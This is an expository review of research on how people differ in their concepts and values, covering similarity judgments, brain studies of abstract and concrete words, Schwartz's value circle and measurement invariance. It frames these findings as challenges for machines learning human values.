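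*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) nevertheless repeats it in a human baseline for testing language models. The baseline also puts the probability that a word has more than one concept at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, whereas Marti and colleagues find it almost impossible that any of the words has only one, so these are almost certainly different quantities. Murthy and colleagues had ten small open models answer as if they were many different people and found that none matched human diversity. Models with further training on human or AI preferences were generally even less diverse. A developer who used such models in place of people would have underestimated how much people differ.

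People are poor judges of how many others agree with them. Marti and colleagues found that participants typically expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer as them, even when almost nobody did. Their guesses rose only on the questions with the most agreement. For example, those who thought a seal was more like a whale expected 75% of people to agree. Two thirds is a reasonable guess on average if true agreement lies between 55% and 77%, but it is far too high for people in a small minority. A machine could therefore learn very little from Nora's confidence that Paul agrees with her.

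People may also disagree because an item is ambiguous, like a face halfway between happy and sad. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate this from differences in concepts in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces, one feature at a time, to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, then asked 684 others to rate the results. When judging whether a face showed a positive or a negative emotion, raters disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But when rating how happy a face was, they disagreed more about the clearly happy faces than the ambiguous ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale. Leaving out borderline cases would therefore not remove all the disagreement from the data an AI learns from.

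An earlier experiment comes closer to the lottery. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people to classify borderline cases using pairs such as fair or unfair and just or unjust. In one case, an employer pays none of the workers because there isn't enough money to pay them all. Martí and colleagues estimated about five concepts per word, both for political words such as "fairness" and for common nouns such as "sun".

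This is weak evidence for the number five. Fewer than 50 people judged each word, on only ten cases. For a group of that size, the restaurant model starts with an average of four to five clusters before any data are added, and a different starting assumption raised the estimate to seven. The researchers also chose cases that would divide people. Someone who calls the employer unfair may have an unusual concept of fairness, or may have the usual one and feel strongly about unpaid work.

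### One map, opposite answers

People can give opposite answers even when they place every animal at the same point on the same map. Carroll and Chang (1970) worked out how in *Analysis of individual differences in multidimensional scaling*, which introduced the INDSCAL method. The distance between items i and j for one person is

d² = w₁(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + w₂(xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² + …

where xᵢ₁ is the position of item i on the first dimension and w₁ is the weight that this person gives to that dimension. Some models of preference use personal weights in much the same way.

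Suppose Nora and Paul both compare animals by kinship and size, and both place three of them as follows.

| Animal | Kinship | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | 1 | 2 |
| Whale | 2 | 6 |
| Penguin | 6 | 1 |

The seal and the whale differ by 1 in kinship and 4 in size, so the squared differences are 1 and 16. The squared differences between the seal and the penguin are 25 and 1. Nora gives kinship a weight of 0.8 and size a weight of 0.2. Her squared distance from the seal is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4 for the whale and 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.2 for the penguin, so she chooses the whale. Paul gives kinship a weight of 0.2 and size a weight of 0.8. His squared distances are 13 for the whale and 5.8 for the penguin, so he chooses the penguin.

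They disagree completely about this question, though they accept the same facts about all three animals. A machine that treated this disagreement as a different concept of a seal might start from scratch, when it only needed to learn Paul's weights.

A smooth spread of weights could also look like several separate concepts. In this example, people switch from the penguin to the whale when the weight on kinship passes 0.385. Someone with a weight of 0.38 and someone with 0.39 would give opposite answers to this question but the same answers to nearly all the others. With two dimensions, each question has at most one such switching point. Suppose that 24 of the 36 questions have one and that these points are evenly spaced. A person at either end of the range would then differ from a person in the middle on 12 questions. Allowing for the usual inconsistency, they would match on about 23 of the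 36, fewer than the 26 needed to share a cluster. The clustering model would therefore tend to put people from the two ends and the middle into three different clusters, even if there were no gaps in the spread of weights. A third or fourth dimension could add more clusters.

So continuous variation in weights could produce several clusters. It's hard to tell whether that happened, because the model sorts people directly by their answers and never fits a shared map. Marti and colleagues note that a separate method for plotting the answers produced similar groupings, but that method can also create clumps from smooth data. A better test would fit both a weighted map and a set of clusters to some of each person's answers, then compare how well each predicts the rest. Higashi's results for artworks favour the continuous view, since the raters with reversed preferences were the tail of a single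 distribution.

Colón and Rogers's *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects* used 32 generated pictures of faces that varied in only five ways: age, race, gender, urban or rural background, and time of day. This made it easier to see what people were weighting. The study did the same for places and objects, with some different attributes. About 40 people per set each made some 600 comparisons, enough to draw a separate map for every person. Grouping similar maps produced three clusters for faces and two each for places and objects.

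The researchers then tested how well a cluster's map could predict each attribute of a picture, where guessing would be right half the time. In one face cluster, the map predicted race and gender perfectly and age almost perfectly, but it was little better than guessing for background and time of day. In another, it was 91% accurate for background, 82% for time of day and 86% for race, but only about as accurate as guessing for gender and age. People in the two clusters seem to have weighted known attributes differently, giving some almost no weight.

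The two object clusters, by contrast, were nearly the same, since both organised the pictures mainly by type and size. Colón and Rogers chose the number of clusters using a score that can't be calculated for a single cluster, so their method would have divided people into at least two groups even if no real groups existed.

### From animals to artifacts

Each person in the similarity experiment judged only one target, so it could not show whether someone who relies on size when thinking about seals also relies on it for chickens or trains. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, looked for such general habits. They distinguished taxonomic similarity, between things of the same kind, from thematic similarity, between things that occur together. For example, a cow is taxonomically closer to a caribou but thematically closer to a rooster.

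In the first of three experiments, 54 people answered 150 questions that set these two kinds of similarity against each other. Most people relied strongly on taxonomy, but a second group relied on it much less. The two kinds of similarity predicted answers better than chance for about 36 of the 54 people. The others may have used properties that the researchers hadn't measured, or different properties for different animals.

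In a second experiment, people also judged artifacts, such as whether a train is more like a motorcycle, which is also a vehicle, or a platform, where people find trains. Among 80 people, the taxonomic bias for animals correlated with the taxonomic bias for artifacts at 0.33, so a person's bias in one domain accounted for only about 11% (0.33 squared) of the variation in the other. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because Duan and Lupyan estimated each bias from only about 20 questions. Still, a machine that had learned Paul's weights from animals could make only a rough guess at his weights for artifacts, and presumably a worse one for lotteries.

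A correlation between domains makes it less likely that people differ only in what they know about seals. But they could still differ in what they mean by "similar", which would affect their judgments about trains too. Duan and Lupyan therefore tested whether the bias affected a task that didn't mention similarity. One person wrote three clues for a word, such as "glass", "water" and "flowers" for "vase", and another tried to guess the word.

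Guessers did better when they or the person who wrote the clues had a strong taxonomic bias. With a pair's average bias held constant, guessers did worse the more the two biases differed, but this effect was less than half as large as that of the clue writer's bias, and its confidence interval reached zero. Having similar biases helped mainly when both were strong. Only the bias for artifacts predicted success, even for animal words. The experiment suggests that these differences can affect communication a little, at least when the guesser can't ask a question.

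### Communicating with different concepts

Lupyan and colleagues consider three explanations for why people who differ this much seem to understand each other. The differences may matter only in unusual situations, people may quickly notice and repair misunderstandings, or serious misunderstandings may be more common than anyone realises. Different explanations can be true of different subjects. Nora and Paul could talk about finches for years without discovering that one of them thinks mainly of kinship and the other of size. They could also discuss fair pay for years without noticing that they differ, if they talked only about hard work and laziness and never about the lottery.

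Kabbach and Herbelot go further and argue that successful communication may not require similar concepts. Their evidence comes from computer models that represent each word by the contexts it occurs in. They trained each model on a different collection of text to represent speakers with different backgrounds. Such a model normally keeps the dimensions that account for most of the variation in its data. Kabbach and Herbelot instead selected the dimensions that best reproduced a set of human similarity ratings, as a simple version of two speakers adjusting to each other.

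This nearly always improved the match with the ratings, but it didn't reliably align the models' whole vocabularies. Two models could match on the words under discussion but differ in the rest of their structures. Sometimes two structures also aligned better when the researchers chose uncorrelated dimensions. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that speakers need compatible concepts more than matching ones, and that communication is mostly a matter of avoiding conflict.

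The models only show that this is possible, since they have no goals and can't ask what a word means. Kabbach and Herbelot warn that if even a tiny overlap counts as similarity, the idea of similar concepts becomes nearly useless. But their argument still implies that Nora and Paul's success in talking to each other is poor evidence that a machine could use her concepts to predict his choices. To talk, they need to coordinate on the matter at hand, while the machine may have to predict what Paul would want in a case they have never discussed.

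Differences between people's concepts cause more trouble when nobody can ask for clarification. Kabbach and Herbelot mention early computer interfaces that relied on typed words. When people named a function, their agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, so most users would not have understood a command that was obvious to its designer.

Duan and Lupyan describe a similar problem with an American survey that asked, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" In follow-up questions, about half of the respondents said they had counted only puffs that they inhaled. Some 23% had counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54% would count a cigarette after a single puff. Two people with identical smoking histories could therefore give opposite answers, and a machine trained on those answers would wrongly learn that their behaviour differed. Across 37 everyday concepts that the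 same researchers studied, only 51% of respondents accepted the majority's interpretation.

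## Whether people differ more over abstract words than concrete ones

People disagree even about things they can see, such as what counts as smoking a cigarette, and they can't see freedom or equality at all. Psychologists measure this difference by asking people to rate words from abstract to concrete, where a concrete word refers to something they can experience directly through their senses or actions. *Beyond concreteness* notes that raters reliably call "banana" concrete and "freedom" and "justice" abstract. Most words for values are probably near the abstract end, so if people differ more over abstract words, experiments on concepts like seals and penguins will understate how much they differ over values.

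People's own judgments suggest that they differ more over abstract words than concrete ones. Brain recordings give conflicting results, and those using the largest set of words, from October 2026, suggest the opposite. Some of the extra disagreement in people's judgments may come from the same person answering differently at different times, or from people thinking of different senses of the same word.

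### Ninety words and twenty people

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared the meanings of 90 Chinese nouns across 20 adults. According to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*, the nouns ranged from physical objects to logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect", and included social and emotional concepts. One measure of a word's meaning was the pattern of words each person rated as near to it or far from it in meaning. The other was the pattern of brain activity the word evoked.

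On both measures, people differed more over a word the more abstract it was. Wang and Bi could model the size of the disagreement from how much sensory or language experience goes with a word. This makes sense if people see similar bananas but learn "effect" from different sentences. People also disagreed considerably about concrete words. Lupyan and colleagues, who include Bi, cite this study for the finding that correlations between people's sortings of concrete words rarely exceed 0.5.

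Twenty people form 190 pairs, and each person belongs to 19 of them, so one unusual participant affects a tenth of the comparisons. A sample like this can reveal a trend across 90 words, because the same people judged the concrete and the abstract ones, but it is much less informative about any single word. If one adult in ten had an unusual concept of "effect", a random sample of 20 would include none of them 12% of the time. If one in twenty had it, the sample would include none of them 36% of the time.

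A larger sample wouldn't solve another problem, which is that people's answers can differ because their concepts differ or because each person's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose Nora's and Paul's true patterns for a word correlate at r, and repeating the measurement on either of them would give a correlation of a with the first attempt. On average, the correlation between their measured patterns will be

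r × a.

Suppose r is 0.8 for both "banana" and "freedom", but a is 0.9 for "banana" and 0.5 for "freedom". The measured correlations, r × a, will be 0.72 and 0.40. Nora and Paul will seem to disagree more about freedom, even though their concepts match equally well for both words.

### Individual or merely unstable

Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, point out that Wang and Bi didn't test whether a person's pattern for a word stays the same over time. They used brain scans of 45 people who had listened to four stories of about 7 to 14 minutes each. They selected the most concrete 30% and the most abstract 30% of the nouns in the stories, 187 of each. For each person and each story, they estimated the activity pattern that each group of nouns evoked in about 200 brain regions.

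For each brain region, Botch and Finn checked whether a person's pattern in one story was closer to their own pattern in another story than to anyone else's. Patterns for concrete nouns identified the right person 14% of the time on average, and patterns for abstract nouns 6.4%, compared with 2.2% (one in 45) for guessing. Botch and Finn also subtracted each person's average similarity to other people from their similarity to themselves. This difference was larger for concrete nouns in 72 regions and for abstract nouns in none.

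People can differ more over abstract words even though concrete concepts are more specific to the individual, because a pattern can be similar across people and still be recognisable as one person's. Suppose Nora's pattern for concrete nouns correlates at 0.30 with her own pattern in another story and at 0.20 with Paul's, while for abstract nouns the correlations are 0.10 and 0.08. The concrete patterns are then both more widely shared and easier to trace to Nora. Like Wang and Bi, Botch and Finn found that abstract patterns varied more between people, but they dispute the explanation. They think the variation comes less from individual differences in meaning than from a general instability in how the brain represents abstractness.

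This explanation is less secure than the result. The stories contained different words, so a person's pattern for abstract nouns might come mostly from nouns like "idea" in one story and "plan" in another. Their concept of freedom could be stable even if the average over a story's abstract nouns was not. To address this, Botch and Finn grouped nouns with related meanings, such as "bread" and "cheese", and compared each group across stories. The abstract groups were still less stable than the concrete ones. But a person's patterns for two different concrete groups were also more alike than their patterns for the same abstract group in two stories, which would be strange if the patterns mainly reflected what the words mean.

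Botch and Finn suggest that concrete words share a signature because they are easy to picture. If so, Nora's scans may be identifiable by how her brain pictures things in general, and a machine would learn little from them about what she means by "bread" and nothing about what she values.

Other evidence suggests that people do have stable individual patterns. Durstewitz and Buehler cite a 2025 brain study by Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues in which person-specific signatures explained over 30% of the variance within a participant but less than 2% in other participants. Social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people. Because many values concern how people treat each other, differences over social concepts may matter more for value learning than the average difference over all abstract words.

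### The opposite result

*Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026) found that abstract nouns produced more consistent patterns of brain activity across people than concrete nouns did. The researchers scanned people while they rated how familiar they were with nouns, using 806 nouns across three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 participants. All three experiments showed the effect. In the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions, the correlations between a noun's concreteness and its consistency across people were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The result held after adjusting for how common and how long the words were, how early people learn them and how varied their contexts are.

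Mazurchuk and colleagues argue that abstract words are also grounded in experience, but of a social and emotional kind. They used nine times as many words as Wang and Bi and more people in each experiment, so their evidence about brain activity is stronger. But it doesn't show that people agree more about what abstract words mean. If every abstract noun activated the same social and emotional regions in everybody, each noun's pattern would be very consistent across people, even if the patterns for "freedom" and "justice" were identical. A more relevant test would be whether Nora's pattern for "freedom" is closer to Paul's for "freedom" than to his for "justice".

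The result may also depend on which brain regions researchers examine. In *Dependence on Linguistic and Sensory Experience Predicts Individual Differences of Word Representation*, Song, Wang and Cai (2024) scanned people's brains using another 90 words, chosen to depend mainly on language, mainly on the senses, or moderately on both. Representations of words that depend on language differed more between people in sensory regions, and representations of words that depend on the senses differed more in language regions. Perhaps people share whatever a word mainly depends on and vary in what they add to it. For example, hearing "effect" might make one person picture falling dominoes and another picture nothing.

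### Abstract words in English and Mandarin

Vargas and Just (2022), in *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, came closer to the test needed for "freedom" and "justice". They scanned the brains of native English and Mandarin speakers while showing them 28 abstract words, six times each. After exclusions, nine English speakers and seven Mandarin speakers remained. A program learned the activity pattern for each word from some of the data, then ranked all 28 words by how well they fitted a new pattern. It scored 1 if the correct word came first and 0 if it came last, and would average 0.5 by guessing.

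When the program learned from the same person's other trials, it scored 0.83 for English speakers and 0.77 for Mandarin speakers. When it learned from other speakers of the same language, it scored 0.74 and 0.73. Across languages, the score fell to 0.65, which puts the correct word about tenth out of 28. The original words came from seven categories of four. The published scores average as follows.

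| Category | Between English speakers | Between Mandarin speakers | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Social | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Law | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Metaphysics | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Religion | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Vargas and Just treated all 28 words as abstract, yet "force" and "pride" carried over well between languages, while "spirituality" and "exoneration" scored below 0.5. "Ethics", at 0.56, was barely above chance. With so few people and only four words per category, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The method also explains some of the drop in scores between languages. For that comparison, the program used only brain locations linked to a few shared dimensions. It scored 0.69 when it could use the most stable locations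 anywhere in the brain.

Abstractness seems too coarse a category to predict disagreement about values. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus Paper*, accept that abstract concepts vary more across people and cultures than concrete ones, but they warn against dividing concepts into two kinds. Emotional concepts, for instance, rely more on sensations inside the body, while concepts of quantity, space and time rely more on the senses and movement. Agreement also varies among concrete words. Durstewitz and Buehler review studies in which people agreed more about the features of everyday categories such as "apple" than about those of broader categories such as "fruit" or narrower ones such as "Granny Smith".

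Vargas and Just found four dimensions of meaning in the brain data: how far a concept depends on words, whether it refers to the self, how social it is and whether it follows rules. They attribute differences between the languages to how prominent each dimension is for a particular concept. This resembles a common map with personal weights, except that the weights can change from one concept to the next. When 20 other people rated the words on these dimensions, the English and Mandarin averages correlated at 0.90 or more for three dimensions and at 0.67 for dependence on words. These correlations compare group averages, so they may hide large differences within each group.

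Before the scans, participants wrote down three properties of each concept. English speakers tended to describe equality partly in social terms, and Mandarin speakers in mathematical terms. Vargas and Just attribute this to the two words rather than to any difference in brain function. They had listed equality under mathematics from the start, and their Mandarin word for it was 相等 (xiāngděng), whereas Mandarin speakers usually call social equality 平等 (píngděng). The study is therefore not evidence that Mandarin speakers lack the concept of social equality or care less about it.

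The brain data don't clearly support the mathematical reading either. In the analysis of Mandarin speakers alone, "equality" had the third-highest score of all 28 words on the dimension that Vargas and Just call social content. That label may be wrong, since the scores correlated at only 0.27 with Mandarin speakers' ratings of how social the words were. Among English speakers, "equality" was the hardest word to recognise from other people's brain patterns, at 0.58, possibly because some speakers were thinking about rights and others about sums.

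### Senses and concepts

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) distinguishes homonyms, whose meanings, or senses, are unrelated (the bark of a tree or a dog), from polysemous words, whose senses are related (athletes, paint and rivers all "run"). Nearly all common words are ambiguous in one of these ways. Two people with the same concepts may therefore answer a question differently because a word in it brings a different concept to mind for each of them.

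Duan and Lupyan found that when people judged definitions of "pressure", 35% favoured physical ones, such as a force pushing on an object. The other 65% gave more support to social ones, such as manipulating what someone does or thinks, but they accepted the physical definitions too, so they evidently had both concepts. Two people picked at random would favour different senses about 46% of the time. Lupyan and colleagues found three such groups for "energy".

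This problem may be worse for abstract words. *CONcreTEXT norms* suggests that people agree less about the properties of abstract words because these words generally have more possible meanings. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* gives the example of "life", which can mean being alive, the span of a person's existence or a prison sentence. If participants see a word on its own and think of different senses, researchers may count this as a difference in concepts. This could explain some of the variation that Wang and Bi found.

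A machine can often make the sense of a word clear with a few words of context, for example by asking about "equal pay" instead of "equality". Added context can't settle Nora and Paul's disagreement, because both know that "fair" refers to how the lottery money is divided but disagree about which division is fair.

Senses and concepts are even harder to separate in ordinary writing. In *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, Johns (2024) collected everything 500 people had written in his Reddit samples, between 3.8 and 32.3 million words each. The smallest of these totals amounts to about 1,000 words a day for ten years. Johns built a model of word meanings for each person by counting which words occurred together, then compared the models. He found substantial differences in meaning between people, which depended partly on how concrete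 a word was, how varied its contexts were and how people used it socially.

Suppose Paul writes mostly about card games and Nora mostly about raising children. In his posts, "fair" will often occur near "deal" and "shuffle", and in hers near "share" and "turn". Models built from their posts will differ even if they have the same concept of fairness. Durstewitz and Buehler make this criticism of Johns's method, and add that counting nearby words doesn't resolve ambiguity. *Centroid analysis* notes that Johns also found differences within the same person's writing when the topic changed. If Paul's model changes when he moves from cards to politics, a machine that learned from his posts about cards could misread what he means by "fair" in an election.

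Durstewitz and Buehler reduce the problem by giving everyone the same instructions and asking for a full-sentence definition. To learn whether people really differ more over "fair" than over "banana", researchers would also have to specify the sense of each word and question the same people more than once. Otherwise they could mistake someone's passing thought about fairness in card games for that person's lasting view of what is fair.

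## Whether the same structure of values appears within each person

Even if Nora and Paul meant the same thing by "fair", a machine would still have to learn how much each of them cares about fairness compared with success, safety or family custom. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has proposed that everyone's values form the same circle, no matter how each person ranks them. If he is right, a machine could use a few of Paul's priorities to guess the rest. But most of the evidence for the circle comes from correlations across people, which can show a pattern that no single person has. Tests within individuals support a rough version of the circle for many people. Still, a machine can't learn from the circle which acts a person thinks a value calls for.

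### Schwartz's circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, guide people's lives and matter more to some people than to others. He derives ten of them from the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others and what groups need to survive. The table lists them in order around the circle, so security is next to power.

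| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status and control | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and nature | Self-transcendence |
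| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |

Neighbouring values are compatible because the same act often serves both. For example, someone who works for personal success may also gain status. But they will have less time to help other people, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Likewise, seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs. Equality and social justice belong to universalism. Paul's respect for ownership is harder to place, since it could come from conformity, security or something else.

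Researchers usually measure these values with one of two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 goals from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 (supremely important). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of people with different goals and rate how similar each person described is to them, from 1 to 6. Researchers average the relevant answers to give each person ten scores, one for each value. They then correlate every pair of scores across people and use multidimensional scaling to place strongly correlated values close together.

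The resulting map is roughly circular in many countries. Schwartz reports supporting evidence from 67 nations, and *An overview of the Schwartz theory of basic values* extends this to 82 countries. When researchers in 18 countries added goals they thought the list had missed, the new goals fitted into the existing ten values. The theory treats the circle as a continuum, so the number of values doesn't have to be ten. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* divides the circle into 19 narrower values and tests them on 6,059 people in ten countries.

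The conflicts between values are less obvious in the original ratings. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed a survey of 54,673 people in 29 European countries. All but one of the 45 correlations between the ten values were positive, because some people rate nearly everything highly. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of their ratings, which is called centring. But centring makes each person's ten scores add up to zero, so if the scores vary equally, they must correlate at about −0.11 (−1/9) on average, even if the original ratings were random. A negative correlation after centring is therefore weak evidence that two values conflict. The circular order of the values is better supported, since it appears with or without centring.

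### A pattern that nobody has

Correlations across people can also be misleading about the individuals they come from. Suppose Nora, Paul and a third person, Rosa, each rate three values from 1 to 6.

| Person | Power | Achievement | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Rosa | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Paul | 3 | 6 | 4 |

These three people all rate achievement closer to benevolence than to power. But across them, power and achievement correlate at +1, and both correlate at −1 with benevolence, so a map based on the correlations would put power and achievement together and benevolence far away. The map would differ from the ratings because correlations don't depend on how important each value is on average.

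The European survey shows a similar pattern. Average ratings of self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours on the circle, differed by 1.01 points on the six-point scale, while those of self-direction and security, which are on opposing sides, differed by only 0.12. A machine designed on the assumption that neighbours always have similar importance would make large mistakes about how important stimulation is to people.

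### People and values on one map

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz tested the circle within individuals in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* They used a method called unfolding, which places people and values on the same map. The more important a value is to a person, the closer together the two should be. The method turns each rating into a target distance by subtracting it from a constant, such as the top of the scale. It then looks for the map with the smallest total error, adding up for every person and every value

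(δ − b × d)²

where δ is the target distance, d is the distance on the map and b sets the map's scale.

Suppose the values lie on a circle of radius 1 and Paul is at distance r from its centre. His squared distance from a value is

1 + r² − 2r cos θ

where θ is the angle between Paul and the value, as seen from the centre. Importance therefore falls gradually on both sides of the value he cares about most. If he is 0.6 from the centre in the direction of self-enhancement, his distance is 0.4 from self-enhancement and 1.6 from self-transcendence. He is about 1.17 from both openness and conservation, so those two opposites matter equally to him. The same geometry could explain the small gap between self-direction and security in Europe, where people gave the highest average importance to benevolence and universalism, which lie between them.

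Someone who fits the circle can't rate two opposite values highly and everything else low. In the invented table, Rosa gives achievement and benevolence 5 out of 6, so both should be 1 unit away from her. If those two values are exactly opposite, no point on the circle can be more than 1.5 units from her, but she gives power a 2, which should put it 4 units away. Unfolding could show that Rosa doesn't fit, which the correlations across people could not.

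Borg, Bardi and Schwartz studied 327 British psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 Iranian students. They centred the ratings before analysing them. According to Borg and Bardi, the values formed a circle in all five samples, with the people scattered inside it.

Centring makes this test difficult because distances are calculated by subtracting ratings from a maximum, and centred ratings have no natural maximum. Researchers have to choose a constant instead, and a large one makes different ratings look alike. For example, subtracting ratings of 6 and 1 from 100 gives distances of 94 and 99, so a person seems almost equally far from both values. With a large enough constant, a map that places everybody at the centre of a circle of values would fit any ratings almost perfectly.

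Borg and Bardi avoided this difficulty by using the original ratings and subtracting each from the top of the scale. The circle appeared again in every sample, but the map now needed a third dimension, which mostly reflected how highly each person rated values overall. Among the 69 students, the values' positions correlated at 0.96 with those from the centred ratings. A two-dimensional map of the students' original ratings fitted better than chance but showed no circle. So the method doesn't automatically produce a circle, and a statistically significant fit doesn't prove there is one.

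The results support the circle as a description of many individuals, but it can fit well overall and still describe some people badly. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Gollan and Witte that examined how well the circle fitted individual people across 17 European countries. Those it fitted badly were younger than most and favoured values that people usually consider less important. An AI that relied on the circle would therefore tend to make its worst mistakes about people with unusual priorities.

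Other studies have followed the same people over time, including four reported in *The structure of intraindividual value change*. In those four, when one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to become slightly more important and conflicting ones less important. Such changes within a person are closer to what Schwartz means by conflict than correlations between different people are.

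Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, looked at shorter periods. They repeatedly asked 374 people during their daily lives about the values behind what they were doing, covering 13,873 acts. The circle appeared for acts that people had chosen, but not for acts that they hadn't. This makes sense if the circle comes from trade-offs, since someone who has to attend a meeting isn't choosing between values. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, compared general priorities with momentary ones, both between and within people. All four structures resembled the circle to some degree but also deviated from it.

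A poor fit may also be temporary. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues) compared the values of 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures with the theory's circle and with the pattern in each young person's own sample, and found that incoherent values tended to come before a change in values. If a teenager's answers don't fit the circle, an AI might do better to ask again later than to treat them as settled.

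### What people think the values mean

All these studies measured how important values are to people rather than what people think the values mean. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only a modest correlation (−0.26) between how similar two values are in meaning and how much they differ in importance.

Coelho and colleagues asked people directly how similar values are in meaning. When 109 psychology students compared 16 values, their average map matched Schwartz's model at 0.86, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When people compared the ten broader values, the match was 0.89 in Britain and 0.92 in Brazil. But the match was only 0.49 when 129 British people sorted all 57 values into piles. Their map had socially focused values at one end and personally focused ones at the other, and largely lacked the circle's second dimension.

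In the most relevant experiment, researchers asked 152 people to each arrange the 57 values on a screen, with similar values close together. For 90 of them (59%), the arrangement matched Schwartz's model significantly better than chance. About eight would have done so by luck, so the circle seems to describe, at least loosely, the way many people understand values. The match can only be loose because the model gave the 57 values just four expected positions, one for each wider group.

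The other 62 people may have organised the values differently, or they may have found the task difficult. More educated people tended to match the model better, with a correlation of 0.28. Coelho and colleagues suggest that this could reflect either more sophisticated concepts or a better understanding of the words.

### Comparing values across countries

Finding the same circle in two countries doesn't show that people there care about the same values equally. It doesn't even show that the same answer means the same thing in both places. Researchers check this by testing for measurement invariance, using a simple model of how a person answers a question:

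answer = intercept + loading × importance + error.

The loading says how much the answer rises when the value becomes one unit more important to the person. The intercept is the answer the model would expect at zero importance. There are three increasingly strict tests:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same values in each country. It allows researchers to say that the values have the same basic structure, but not to compare their size.
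- Metric invariance adds equal loadings. Researchers can then compare how strongly a value is related to, say, voting or religion in each country.
- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which lets researchers compare national averages.

Suppose the importance of equality is 4 for people in two countries, and the loading is 0.8 in both. If the intercept is 1 in one country and 1.5 in the other, the average answers will be 4.2 and 4.7. A machine would wrongly infer from these averages that people in the second country care more about equality.

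Value questionnaires often fail the scalar test. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* used data on the 19 narrower values from eight countries. Only ten of the values passed the exact scalar test, but all 19 passed an approximate version that allowed small measurement differences between countries. How much those differences matter depends on how much the countries' values actually differ.

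National differences in values are generally small. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three datasets: one of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and two of representative samples, covering 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. On average, a person's country explained only 2–12% of the variance in ratings, and the rest was within countries.

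If a share s of the variance in people's priorities lies between countries, the typical difference between two people from different countries is about 1/√(1 − s) times the difference between two people from the same country. It is 1% larger when the share is 2%, and 7% larger when the share is 12%. Knowing a person's country would therefore do very little to help a machine predict their priorities. Small differences in intercepts could also account for a fair part of these small gaps between countries.

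These tests compare groups, so they don't show that Nora and Paul use the scale in the same way. If Nora rates three values 6, 5 and 4 and Paul rates them 4, 3 and 2, their centred ratings are identical. Nora may care more about all three values, or she may give high ratings to everything. In the European survey, people with higher average ratings were more likely to say they had a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Borg and Bardi think this may show that values guide some people more strongly than others. But a habit of giving positive answers could produce the same correlation, so a machine would also need evidence from what Nora does.

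### The acts people connect with a value

Two people can also agree about the meaning and importance of a value but think of different acts when they hear its name. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, call these examples instantiations. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered, who was involved and what those people did. Each person answered about four of the 23 values, which gave roughly 35 people per value in each country.

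At least half of the participants mentioned the same example in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India. Some of the differences between countries reflected local conditions. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians. For creativity, 57% of British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of Indians. But the examples generally varied more within countries than between them. The Indian results are less reliable because participants answered in English, which many found difficult.

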